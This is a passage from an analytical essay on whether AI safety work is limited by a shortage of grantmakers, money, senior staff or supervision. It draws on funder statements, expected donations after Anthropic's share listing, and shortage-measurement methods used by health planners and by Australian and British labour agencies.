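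Grantmakers who replied to the post only partly agreed. A manager of one small fund had received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare. The fund had accepted about a quarter of them, and roughly half were clearly not good enough. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought that funders had already made the easy grants. The remaining projects often had a vague plan, an inexperienced team or no team at all, so each took more work to judge and improve. The grantmaker suspected that lowering the standard would do harm, but couldn't easily explain why.

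### The shortage of grantmakers

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and began seeking money from other donors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Its present and former staff now make a stronger version of the 2019 argument. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected more than $1 billion in 2026. At $1 billion, they would average $17 million to $33 million each.

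The count took him 20 minutes and he has little confidence in it. A wider definition that includes programme leaders and advisers gives 70 to 90. His experience on Coefficient's AI policy team is better evidence. In two and a half years there, he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to examine them. Coefficient also paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for other work.

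Hazell was about to join another funder, Astralis, so he had some interest in making his profession look important. But he also admits that his old employer, Coefficient, turned down good proposals and probably hired too slowly, which doesn't make it look good.

That May, a Coefficient manager made the appeal more bluntly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), estimating that a new recruit would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. The manager wrote that with one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". Coefficient expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation alone. The post was a job advertisement, so the manager had a reason to make the job sound valuable.

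Even if the figures are right, a recruit who moves $30 million doesn't add $30 million to the field, because the money would otherwise arrive later. What the recruit saves is the cost of the delay. The median leader in the 2018 survey discounted donations by 16% a year, so $30 million paid a year late would lose about $4 million of its value:

> $30 million × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.16) ≈ $4.1 million

The loss would be $10 million at a discount rate of 50%, which suits someone who expects dangerous AI very soon. 80,000 Hours has very little confidence in the survey's discount rates, but at either rate a good grantmaker is worth far more than their salary. The calculation leaves out projects the recruit creates that nobody else would have thought of, and any harm from bad grants.

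#### Scott Alexander's question

The blogger Scott Alexander asked Hazell why funders didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs. Hazell replied that these people did apply, but that there was a shortage of experienced staff, with perhaps six or more years of work, who could manage others and set a strategy. Funders are also slow to trust a newcomer with a lot of money, because a busy manager can check a research paper more easily than a judgement about whom to fund.

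Alexander raised the question again in May, writing that if Coefficient wanted experienced people, its advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of clever applicants waste their time. lukeprog answered that general grantmaking posts often suit recent graduates, but that managers could take on only so many beginners. He named four people his team had hired around the end of their studies. A later commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

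Coefficient had extended its deadline that month because it had too few applications. It eventually received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that another commenter posted, in a round that also covered biosecurity. lukeprog had written that Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned, and that it doesn't hire a runner-up who falls below its standard, partly because managing a weak recruit takes scarce time. Several readers found this hard to reconcile with the unspent money.

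Their objection has some force. If a grantmaker is worth $4 million a year and a runner-up would be half as good, rejecting the runner-up costs $2 million a year, which would pay for a lot of management. Refusing to hire the runner-up makes sense if a weaker grantmaker would make harmful grants or take up the time of a manager who directs even more money. Coefficient may believe both, but it hasn't shown how it weighs them. One reader suggested a cheaper way to find out: let promising people make very small grants first, and increase their budgets if they do well.

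#### Whether more grantmakers would find good projects

Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, questioned whether there was a shortage. With about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would have 28 people to look after, or about three organisations of ten. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that what mattered was how many people could work on AI safety if funded. Much of the job is finding those people and bringing them in.

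lukeprog made a similar point. At least on his own team, most of the new staff time would probably go into deciding what the field lacks and recruiting founders to supply it, which takes far longer per dollar than reading applications. The value of more grantmakers then depends largely on whether they can create good organisations. Aaron Scher, a reader, noted that Coefficient seemed to have plenty of money and few strong applicants, and that without good evidence about such projects, its staff might do more good by leaving to run something themselves. Coefficient reports strong success so far but has published little that would let an outsider check it.

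The same uncertainty appeared earlier in technical research. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held his team back too much. But when the team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. In that case, more staff would have helped mainly by developing projects, and more money very little.

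### New money from AI companies

Funders may soon have much more to give. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees will also be able to make large donations, but they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

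These sums are promises, and their value depends on the share price. If the shares lost half their value, the founders' $112 billion would become $56 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the founders could withdraw their pledge, and that the company will match some employees' gifts by up to three to one. Much of the money will go to other causes, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are already hoping for some of it.

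Even 1% of the founders' pledge each year would give AI safety about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expected to give to AI work in 2026. The number of grantmakers has grown more slowly than the money. By Hazell's rough count, Coefficient's catastrophic risk staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Some teams have expanded faster. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled in the same time, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

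80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money may take years to reach anyone. It also discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and that the review draws on interviews with Coefficient's staff, so its view is hardly independent of Coefficient's.

### Groups that go short of money

In his exchange with lukeprog, Alexander said he thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million well. Most work on technical safety or train researchers, so the complaint isn't confined to policy. (Alexander sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a rival source of grants.) Another reader noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five organisations, mostly within the past year.

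lukeprog declined to discuss particular groups but explained why a good one might still lack money. It might want donors other than Coefficient, who are harder to find. Its extra work might be useful but less useful than Coefficient's other options. Coefficient might have funded it recently and have no time to look again so soon, or it might be waiting in the queue. Only the second of these reasons has anything to do with the quality of the work.

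When a group wants to limit its reliance on Coefficient, money from other donors can be unusually valuable. For example, a group that will take no more than half its income from Coefficient and has raised $2 million elsewhere can accept only $2 million from Coefficient. Another $1 million from independent donors would let it accept another $1 million from Coefficient, so its budget could grow by $2 million.

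#### Advocacy

Complaints about money are strongest in political advocacy. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws, closed in 2025. Its director argued that funders favour research over advocacy, so good policy ideas accumulate with nobody to turn them into bills or persuade legislators to pass them. He attributed this partly to who makes the grants. By his count, funders' AI safety teams had about four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate, and academic thinkers may find research easier to appreciate.

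He didn't accept the excuse that funders lacked staff. He argued that they could hire more people, or pay headhunters to find them, and meanwhile keep supporting existing groups at the same level. The usual answer is that few capable people want to be full-time grantmakers, though plenty would do it for ten hours a week.

A governance grantmaker who spoke to Żurek defended hiring people without a background in advocacy. The grantmaker argued that moving experienced people into grantmaking takes them away from work that may matter more. It is also hard to find experienced people with the right motives and the other qualities the job needs, so in the grantmaker's view a committed young person is usually the safer choice. This is a reasonable explanation of how the teams hire, but it doesn't show that they judge advocacy well.

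The director's case isn't conclusive either. He needed donations, and one group's closure could reflect a bias against advocacy or doubts about that group's methods or results. The general complaint is more plausible because advocacy is harder to fund. American charities whose donors get a tax deduction can do only limited lobbying, and private foundations can't earmark grants for it. Groups that mainly lobby therefore depend on donors who will give without the deduction.

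#### What the largest funder won't support

Żurek thinks Coefficient probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and reports that it doesn't fund some broad categories of projects because of constraints on its position. Hazell confirms that funders sometimes have firm preferences against things their grantmakers would like to support. This was rarely a problem for him, but he knows others who found it a much bigger one. When one funder is that large, its refusal to fund a type of work can leave that work short of money, however many grantmakers the funder employs.

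Smaller funders can fill some of the gaps, but they may be short of staff too. Żurek cites a 2023 post by Asya Bergal about the Long-Term Future Fund, which struggled to handle its applications and lost fund managers quickly. Donors from AI companies might give grantees more choice of funders, or they might have their own blind spots. Someone whose wealth is in Anthropic shares could lose a lot of money if campaigners slowed AI development. Greg Colbourn, a commenter who wants an international ban on superintelligence, suspects that such holdings already keep money from campaigns for a pause, but he offers no evidence.

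### How money can wait while groups go without

A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. A funder has $100 million a year and ten grantmakers, who can each examine 16 proposals. It receives 200 proposals for $1 million each, and half of them are good enough to fund. The grantmakers examine 160 and approve 80, which leaves $20 million unspent and 40 proposals unread, including 20 good ones. Thirty advocacy groups also need $1 million each but don't apply because the funder doesn't support lobbying.

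| Change | Grants made | Money left over | Good proposals unread | Advocacy groups without money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | $20 million | 20 | 30 |
| Twice the money | 80 | $120 million | 20 | 30 |
| Twice the grantmakers | 100 | $0 | 0 | 30 |
| A new donor with $30 million for advocacy | 80 | $20 million | 20 | 0 |

The funder can be right that it needs grantmakers and has more money than it can spend, while the groups in the last two columns are also right that they need money. A donor who keeps her money because she believes the funder would be making a mistake if she could have paid for the advocacy herself.

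How much money is left over also depends on the funder's standard for accepting proposals. If the ten grantmakers accepted the best 20 of the 80 proposals they had turned down, they would spend the whole $100 million, and the funder would be short of money as well as staff, even though the applicants were the same. A funder with a very high standard will almost always report that money is plentiful and good projects are rare. Hazell's impression in June 2026 was that AI safety funders required less thorough investigation of grants than they had a year earlier, which should leave less money unspent.

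The division is less clear in practice than in this example, where policy would be short of money and every other area short of staff. Coefficient's AI governance team has also been short of staff, and policy groups lost one way to request funding when the team closed its open call.

### How to test a funder's statement

A funder that says it lacks grantmakers could publish a few figures that would let others check. Each explanation predicts something different:

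| Evidence | Too few grantmakers | Too little money | Too few good projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money unspent at the end of the year, compared with the plan | A lot | None | A lot |
| Good proposals refused | Many, for lack of time | Many, for lack of money | Few |
| Share of grants to new groups | Low, because renewals are quicker | Unclear | Low |
| Result of doubling the staff | More grants of the same quality | Little change | Little change, unless staff can create projects |
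| Result of doubling the money | Little change | More grants of the same quality | Little change |

Unspent money is hard to interpret without knowing how much the funder planned to spend. In 2015 Open Philanthropy was giving away a tiny part of its $8 billion, but it seemed to be planning grants of hundreds of millions of dollars a year within a couple of years, so it had not yet meant to spend most of the remaining money. lukeprog writes of millions waiting in an account but doesn't say how far Coefficient's spending fell short of its plans. Even with that figure, a large surplus could mean too few grantmakers or too few good projects.

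Refused proposals are better evidence for telling those two explanations apart, as long as the funder records its reasons when it makes each decision. Proposals that nobody examined shouldn't count as good or bad. The funder could pick 50 of these at random, examine them properly and count how many it would have funded. If 20 of the 50 were good, it would have solid evidence that a lack of staff was making it miss good grants. If only two were good, it would do better to look for founders. For policy groups, the sample would also have to include proposals the funder rejected as outside its remit, or it would miss the gap in advocacy.

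The share of grants to new groups is a weaker sign. *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) took a preference for established organisations as evidence that funders had no time to judge unfamiliar ones. But a funder might keep renewing grants to the same groups because they are the best. Comparing how long newcomers and existing grantees wait for a decision would be more informative.

It is easy to ask funders what they would do with twice the staff or twice the money, and 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey shows that leaders can answer such a question. The answers would be more useful if funders gave them separately for technical research, policy research and advocacy. But a funder that is hiring has a reason to favour staff in its answer, just as a group raising money will favour money.

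Data from past expansions is harder to slant. Coefficient tripled its technical team and Longview more than doubled its number of grantmakers, so both could report how many grants they made before and after, and how well those grants turned out. If a team three times as large made about three times as many grants of similar quality, a shortage of staff had been limiting its grantmaking. If it made only slightly more grants, or had to accept weaker projects, the field had too few projects worth funding.

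In spring 2027, many Anthropic employees will be able to sell or give away most of their shares for the first time, which will test whether the main shortage is of money or of grantmakers. Some will probably give directly to organisations without waiting for a grantmaker's advice. If advocacy groups and others that Coefficient doesn't support then grow and do good work, they lacked money. If most of the donations are still in charitable accounts a year later, the case for more grantmakers will look much stronger than it does now.

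## From a shortage of staff to a neglected field

Even if employers are right that they can't find enough senior researchers or chiefs of staff, AI safety may not be neglected. A shortage means there are too few people to fill the posts, whereas neglect means there are too few people doing the useful work. Health planners keep the two apart. *Forecasting imbalances in the global health labor market and devising policy responses* distinguishes the number of health workers a country needs to meet its goals, the number it demands (roughly, the posts it can fund) and the number it has. Employers have vacancies when demand exceeds supply, but hiring data don't measure how far need exceeds demand.

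### Work that nobody has paid for

Useful work that nobody funds produces no vacancies. It also attracts few applicants, because few people train for jobs that don't exist. The job market for such work can therefore look balanced even though hardly anyone is doing it.

Suppose AI safety had useful work for 500 lobbyists and 150 people who test models. Donors fund 100 lobbying posts, of which 95 are filled, and 140 testing posts, of which 120 are filled. The field is then short of 405 lobbyists and 30 testers, even though testing has four times as many vacancies (20 against five).

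Vacancies may also understate the need for people who can set new agendas in technical research. Employers told MATS Research that they mostly wanted people to run experiments on established lines of research, but MATS Research suggests that training people to set new agendas may be worth more to the field. Employers rarely advertise for a line of research that nobody has started.

AI safety funders, unlike most health ministries, deliberately look for useful work that nobody is doing. If a grantmaker has read a proposal for some kind of work and rejected it on its merits, the lack of jobs doing that work is some evidence that it isn't worth much. The lack of jobs tells us little about the work's value if a funder rules out a whole category in advance, as Coefficient Giving does with some projects, or if nobody had time to read the proposal.

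A harder problem is measuring need. Health planners can at least use a threshold, such as 4.45 health workers per 1,000 people. There is no agreed figure for how many lobbyists or researchers would make advanced AI safe, so the 500 in the example is invented, and a real estimate would be very hard to make.

An area with unfunded work could be an excellent place to donate but a poor place to apply for a job. A donor could pay for the missing lobbyists, but a graduate who needs a salary can't do much to fill the gap without founding an organisation and raising the money. *Health labour market policies in support of universal health coverage*, a study of four African countries, warns that training more health workers without jobs for them risks unemployment and emigration.

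### Why growing fields report more shortages

Countries with many health workers can have larger measured shortages than countries with very few. *Global Health Workforce Labor Market Projections for 2030* estimates a worldwide shortage of over 15 million workers relative to demand. It projects the worst shortages in middle-income countries and the smallest in low-income ones, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, where neither demand nor supply will grow much. But it also projects that most middle- and high-income countries will train enough workers to meet the threshold of need. Sending help to the countries with the largest shortages would therefore miss many of those with the fewest nurses.

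The same thing can happen with two research fields. Suppose one has 2,000 posts and adds 30% a year, and the other has 50 posts and isn't growing. If each new post takes three months to fill, the first field will have about 150 of them open at any time:

> 2,000 × 0.30 × 3 ÷ 12 = 150

The second will have none, ignoring turnover. But one recruit enlarges the small field by 2% and the large one by 0.05%. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the 80,000 Hours formula implies that a recruit to the small field does 40 times as much good.

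This worry has some basis in practice, since MATS Research attributes much of employers' selectivity to the field's rapid growth. CAISI is the opposite case. It was short of money, yet none of its teams was hiring in September 2026.

Growth is some evidence of value, however. Funders tend to expand work that seems to be going well, and a field may grow because researchers have found more useful things to do. In that case the two fields aren't equally tractable, and the next recruit may do more good in the larger one. Someone who could fill one of the 150 posts can also start contributing within months, while the small field may have no money to employ them.

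Comparing how long posts stay open, rather than how many are open, would remove part of the distortion. In the example, a search takes three months in the large field, and there is no reason to expect a shorter search in the small one. If searches in the large field came to take nine months, that would be evidence that suitable people had become hard to find, not just that employers were opening many posts.

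### What a queue measures

Australia has unusually good data on queues of applicants, because a government agency asks employers what happened after they advertised a job. Jobs and Skills Australia's *Occupation Shortage Report* (2026) gives an average of 21.5 applicants per vacancy in the March quarter of 2026. Employers thought 8.3 of them met the formal requirements and 5.2 were suitable. Even so, they filled only 68% of vacancies. Many vacancies may have had no suitable applicant despite the average, and some suitable applicants will have taken other jobs.

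The number of applicants isn't a reliable guide to how hard it is to hire, either. Between the September quarter of 2024 and the March quarter of 2025, applicants per vacancy fell from 32.4 to 23.0, but employers filled a slightly larger share of their vacancies. Over the following year, the number of suitable applicants rose while the share of vacancies filled fell.

The agency's *Occupation Shortage Report* (2026) for the previous quarter linked the earlier surge in applications to people changing jobs more often in a strong labour market, and to living costs that led some to look for extra work. An employer can't infer from either factor how much useful work remains.

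AI safety probably has its own version of this. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, most of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Several interviewees attributed the growth in interest to public discussion of AI risk and to staff cuts at governments, nonprofits and technology companies. If a government department dismisses a thousand policy analysts and a hundred of them apply to GovAI, the number of applicants for AI policy jobs rises, but the amount of useful policy work stays the same.

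Still, when the number of places is fixed, a long queue of capable people reduces what the next applicant adds. If she doesn't apply, somebody nearly as good will take the place. Since neglectedness is supposed to indicate what one more person would contribute, she can reasonably treat the role as less neglected.

A donor should read the same queue differently. In summer 2026, MATS wait-listed 63 applicants whom its mentors had ranked. If a lack of money kept MATS from taking more of them, a donor could turn them into researchers fairly quickly by funding places. That would be much harder in a field that nobody wanted to enter.

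### Senior posts that stay open

Hiring data are most convincing when an employer pays well and still has a senior post open for months. The employer presumably believes that the right person would be worth more than their salary and the cost of the search. Hiring a senior researcher may also let the employer take on several juniors. So a long-standing senior vacancy is decent evidence that a few people could add a great deal.

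A shortage of staff isn't conclusive evidence that a field is neglected, because employers may leave posts empty for fear of hiring badly. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post, that some posts stayed open for months, and that some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a wrong hire. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to advance.

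Suppose a good hire adds value *G*, a bad one does damage *L*, and a candidate has a probability *p* of being good. Hiring is better than leaving the post empty if:

> *p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a good hire adds $1 million and a bad one costs $250,000, the employer should take anyone with more than a 20% chance of being good. If a bad hire costs $1.5 million, that chance must be more than 60%. A good hire is worth $1 million in both cases, but the second job will probably stay open much longer.

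How long a post stays vacant therefore partly reflects how much damage the employer expects from a bad hire. A commenter who had worked in finance and professional services wrote that firms there mostly accept that some hires will be bad, and see an unfilled post as the bigger risk. AI safety employers may have good reasons to be more cautious, particularly if they are small, but long searches don't prove that they do.

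The vacancy is still good news for someone who can show that they are suitable, because hiring them would be worth about $1 million to either employer. That doesn't extend to everyone else, because a field can have ten extremely valuable senior vacancies and almost no use for another thousand graduates. It can also have those vacancies even if it already receives most of the effort it deserves.

### How governments decide what is in shortage

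The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the British government on immigration, uses several signals to identify a shortage. In 2017 it wrote that it would expect a shortage to bring high vacancy rates, rising employment and upward pressure on wages. It later ranked occupations on nine indicators and combined the rankings. Its *Shortage Methodology review* (2023) replaced the combined ranking with four charts, which the committee reads separately, because one overall rank could mislead.

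| Indicator | What would suggest a shortage | Whether anyone could compute it for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, after inflation | A rise | Roughly, for technical posts, from old and new advertisements; government pay scales make it a poor guide for policy |
| Total hours worked | A rise | Only for employers that publish staff numbers, such as GovAI |
| Former workers now without a job | A low number | Not yet, though fellows' LinkedIn profiles would be a start |
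| Online vacancies per 100 employees | A high number | Yes, for employers with public job listings, if they also gave staff numbers |

Vacancies per employee would be the easiest figure to produce. AIS Hiring Snapshot has already counted 69 open roles at eight organisations, so those eight would only need to publish how many people they employ.

The number of former workers without a job would be more useful. The committee weights each one by the likelihood that someone in their situation will start work again within a year. Suppose 60 former alignment researchers are out of work and each has a 50% chance of starting a job. They count as 30 potential workers. If another 1,970 people are employed as alignment researchers, the indicator is:

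> 30 ÷ (1,970 + 30) = 1.5%

The definition counts only people who have already worked in the occupation. For AI safety, it would also need to count fellows who never found a first job, because they are probably the clearest sign of a surplus.

Australia relies more on the share of vacancies that employers fill. Jobs and Skills Australia's *2025 Occupation Shortage List Methodology* (2025) treats a share below 67% as a sign of a shortage at current pay and conditions, though the agency also considers other evidence. At the first stage, the agency rates the smallest occupations as "no shortage" because the data on them are too uncertain. If AI policy were an official occupation with a few hundred workers, it might well get that rating even if its employers were struggling badly to fill jobs.

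Even national statistics often don't settle whether there is a shortage. In its *Temporary Shortage List* (2026), the Migration Advisory Committee found that trends in pay, vacancies and hours since 2019 "rarely pointed conclusively to shortage". It therefore relied mainly on evidence that government departments had gathered with employers, though it described this evidence as generally weak. It gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt and ruled out only seven occupations for lack of a shortage. Much of the evidence about shortages in AI safety comes from interviews, which by this standard aren't an unusual basis for a judgement. In both cases, though, employers and their representatives have an obvious interest in the answer.

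The committee also asked two questions that shortage data can't answer. Before looking for shortages, it decided which occupations mattered to the government's industrial strategy, mostly by checking whether at least half of their workers were in priority sectors. After finding a shortage, it asked whether employers had a credible plan to use more domestic workers and whether immigration was a suitable response. So it never treated a shortage as proof that the work was important or that more recruits were the right remedy. A comparison of alignment research and AI policy needs to judge importance and remedy separately too.

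### Four explanations for the same queue

Jobs and Skills Australia also sorts shortages by cause, according to the Victorian Government. One category is the "suitability gap", where enough applicants are qualified but employers don't consider them suitable, perhaps because the applicants lack experience or the employers are biased. Many reports from AI safety employers fit this category.

Another category, the retention gap, applies when too many workers leave, which seems less important here. In a comment on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 fellows had gone to leading AI companies to work outside their safety teams. That estimate may be low, because people who leave the field are less likely to mention a fellowship.

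Hiring and application data in AI safety could reflect four different situations. The field may be saturated, so that even newcomers with a salary and a good supervisor would add little. It may be short of money. It may be short of experienced people who could fill well-paid posts. Or it may have plenty of senior researchers, but too few who manage newcomers or too few teams for newcomers to join.

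| Signal | Saturated | Short of money | Short of seniors | Short of supervision and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants per junior place | Many | Many | Many | Many |
| Former fellows who can work alone | Many without work | Many without work | Most find work | Most find work |
| Former fellows who need supervision | Many without work | Many without work | Some without work | Many without work |
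| Well-paid senior posts | Filled quickly | Few, but filled quickly | Open for months | Research posts filled, management posts open |
| Pay | Flat | Flat | Rising for experienced people | Rising for managers |
| Effect of more money | Little extra useful work | More hiring within months | Mostly higher pay at first | Slow growth while founders build teams |

Every explanation predicts many applicants for junior places, so the figure that newcomers quote most often helps least to choose between them. The other rows are simplified. For example, a field short of senior staff will usually be short of supervision too.

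The next table gives the explanation that seems to fit each kind of role best. Most of the evidence on generalists doesn't separate technical organisations from policy ones, so the two generalist rows are the least certain.

| Role | Best fit | Main evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, junior | Short of supervision and organisations | Employers' accounts; most older fellows found work | AI is taking over routine work, and MATS turns away willing mentors |
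| Technical, senior | Short of seniors | Two rounds of interviews; rising pay at METR | Some nonprofits pay little and trust only familiar references |
| Technical, generalist | Short of seniors | Hundreds apply and very few are suitable | Employers ask for a lot and pay less than for research |
| Policy, junior | Short of organisations or money | Thousands apply; about 60% of GovAI's fellows find longer-term roles | No placement rate covers the whole area |
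| Policy, senior | Short of seniors in some specialisms, and of money at CAISI | Officials' accounts; CAISI's small budget | Few interviews, mostly American |
| Policy, generalist | Short of seniors or money | GovAI's list of sought-after roles; advocates' complaints about funding | GovAI has recently filled many such posts |

Saturation isn't the best fit for any of the six, but it remains a serious possibility for technical juniors, because a shortage of supervision would look much the same in hiring and application data. Saturation is also unlikely to apply equally to all technical work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds very few programmes that train people in AI security, despite considerable demand for them, so a junior security engineer may face a much better market than a junior who studies how models represent concepts.

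### How far the evidence should move a belief

A small calculation shows why a long queue is such weak evidence. Suppose someone considers only two explanations for the market for technical juniors, saturation and a shortage of supervision, and thinks them equally likely. A fellowship then reports 50 applicants per place. That result had an 80% chance of occurring if the field is saturated and a 70% chance if it is short of supervision. The odds on saturation become:

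> 1 × (0.80 ÷ 0.70) = 1.14

The probability of saturation rises from 50% to 53%. A second fellowship with the same ratio would raise it slightly further, and by less if many of the same people applied to both.

Suppose a researcher follows 100 former fellows whose mentors judged that they could work independently. If the field lacks supervision, employers should compete for these people, but if it is saturated, many of them will struggle to find jobs. The table shows how three possible findings would change the 53%. All the probabilities are invented.

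| Finding | Probability if saturated | Probability if short of supervision | Resulting chance of saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent fellows have no work after a year | 0.50 | 0.10 | 85% |
| Hardly any are without work | 0.10 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 80% of all fellows seem to be in work, but many are missing from the data | 0.40 | 0.60 | 43% |

The first two findings would change the estimate much more than the queue did. The third resembles the existing evidence and is only mildly reassuring, because a rate of 80% could appear even in a saturated field if people without work are harder to trace.

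Finding many independent fellows without work wouldn't prove saturation, because a shortage of money could also leave them without work. Suppose saturation, a shortage of money and a shortage of supervision start out equally likely, and a shortage of money makes both the queue and the unemployed fellows as likely as saturation does. Saturation and a shortage of money would then each have a probability of 46%, and a shortage of supervision 8%. The obvious way to tell saturation from a shortage of money would be to pay some of the unemployed fellows for a year and see whether they produced anything useful.

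Better data on fellows wouldn't be expensive. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. The audit proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, eighteen months after the decision. Most careers are visible online, and programmes already have the scores, but they would need consent or another legal basis for using them. Programmes would probably also have to pool their data, since few have enough applicants near the cutoff.

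If the people who narrowly missed a place worked in AI safety about as often as the fellows did, the field would evidently have had room for more people than the fellowships admitted. If few of them did, the result would be harder to interpret, since the fellowship might have made its fellows better researchers or merely given them a credential. According to the audit, a placement also enlarges the field only if the employer couldn't otherwise have hired someone equally good. Someone would have to ask employers about their second choices to find that out.

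### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

Interviews, advertisements and employers' surveys all suggest that in both technical research and policy, experienced people are harder to find than beginners. These sources probably drew on some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of sources implies. Application figures also leave little doubt that many people want to enter both areas.

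Some apparent contradictions arise because the signals describe different groups of people. MATS can turn away mentors while employers lack supervisors, because mentoring is a much smaller job than managing staff. Generalist programmes can be crowded while employers find almost nobody suitable, because few applicants meet the employers' requirements. The placement rates of earlier fellows come from a time when fewer people were finishing fellowships.

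The evidence on AI policy is harder to reconcile. Fellowship acceptance rates of around half a per cent make it look like the most crowded part of the field, yet MATS applicants interested in policy had only modestly worse odds of admission than others. Low salaries suggest that employers can find the people they want, but employers say they lack political operators. Advocacy groups also say they are short of money, while the largest funder says it has too few grantmakers.

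Each of these could be true of a different part of policy. Well-known think tanks may attract far more good candidates for research posts than they can take, while advocacy groups go without funding and CAISI can't afford the specialists it wants. If so, a single answer about whether AI policy is short of people wouldn't much help someone choosing between those three kinds of work.
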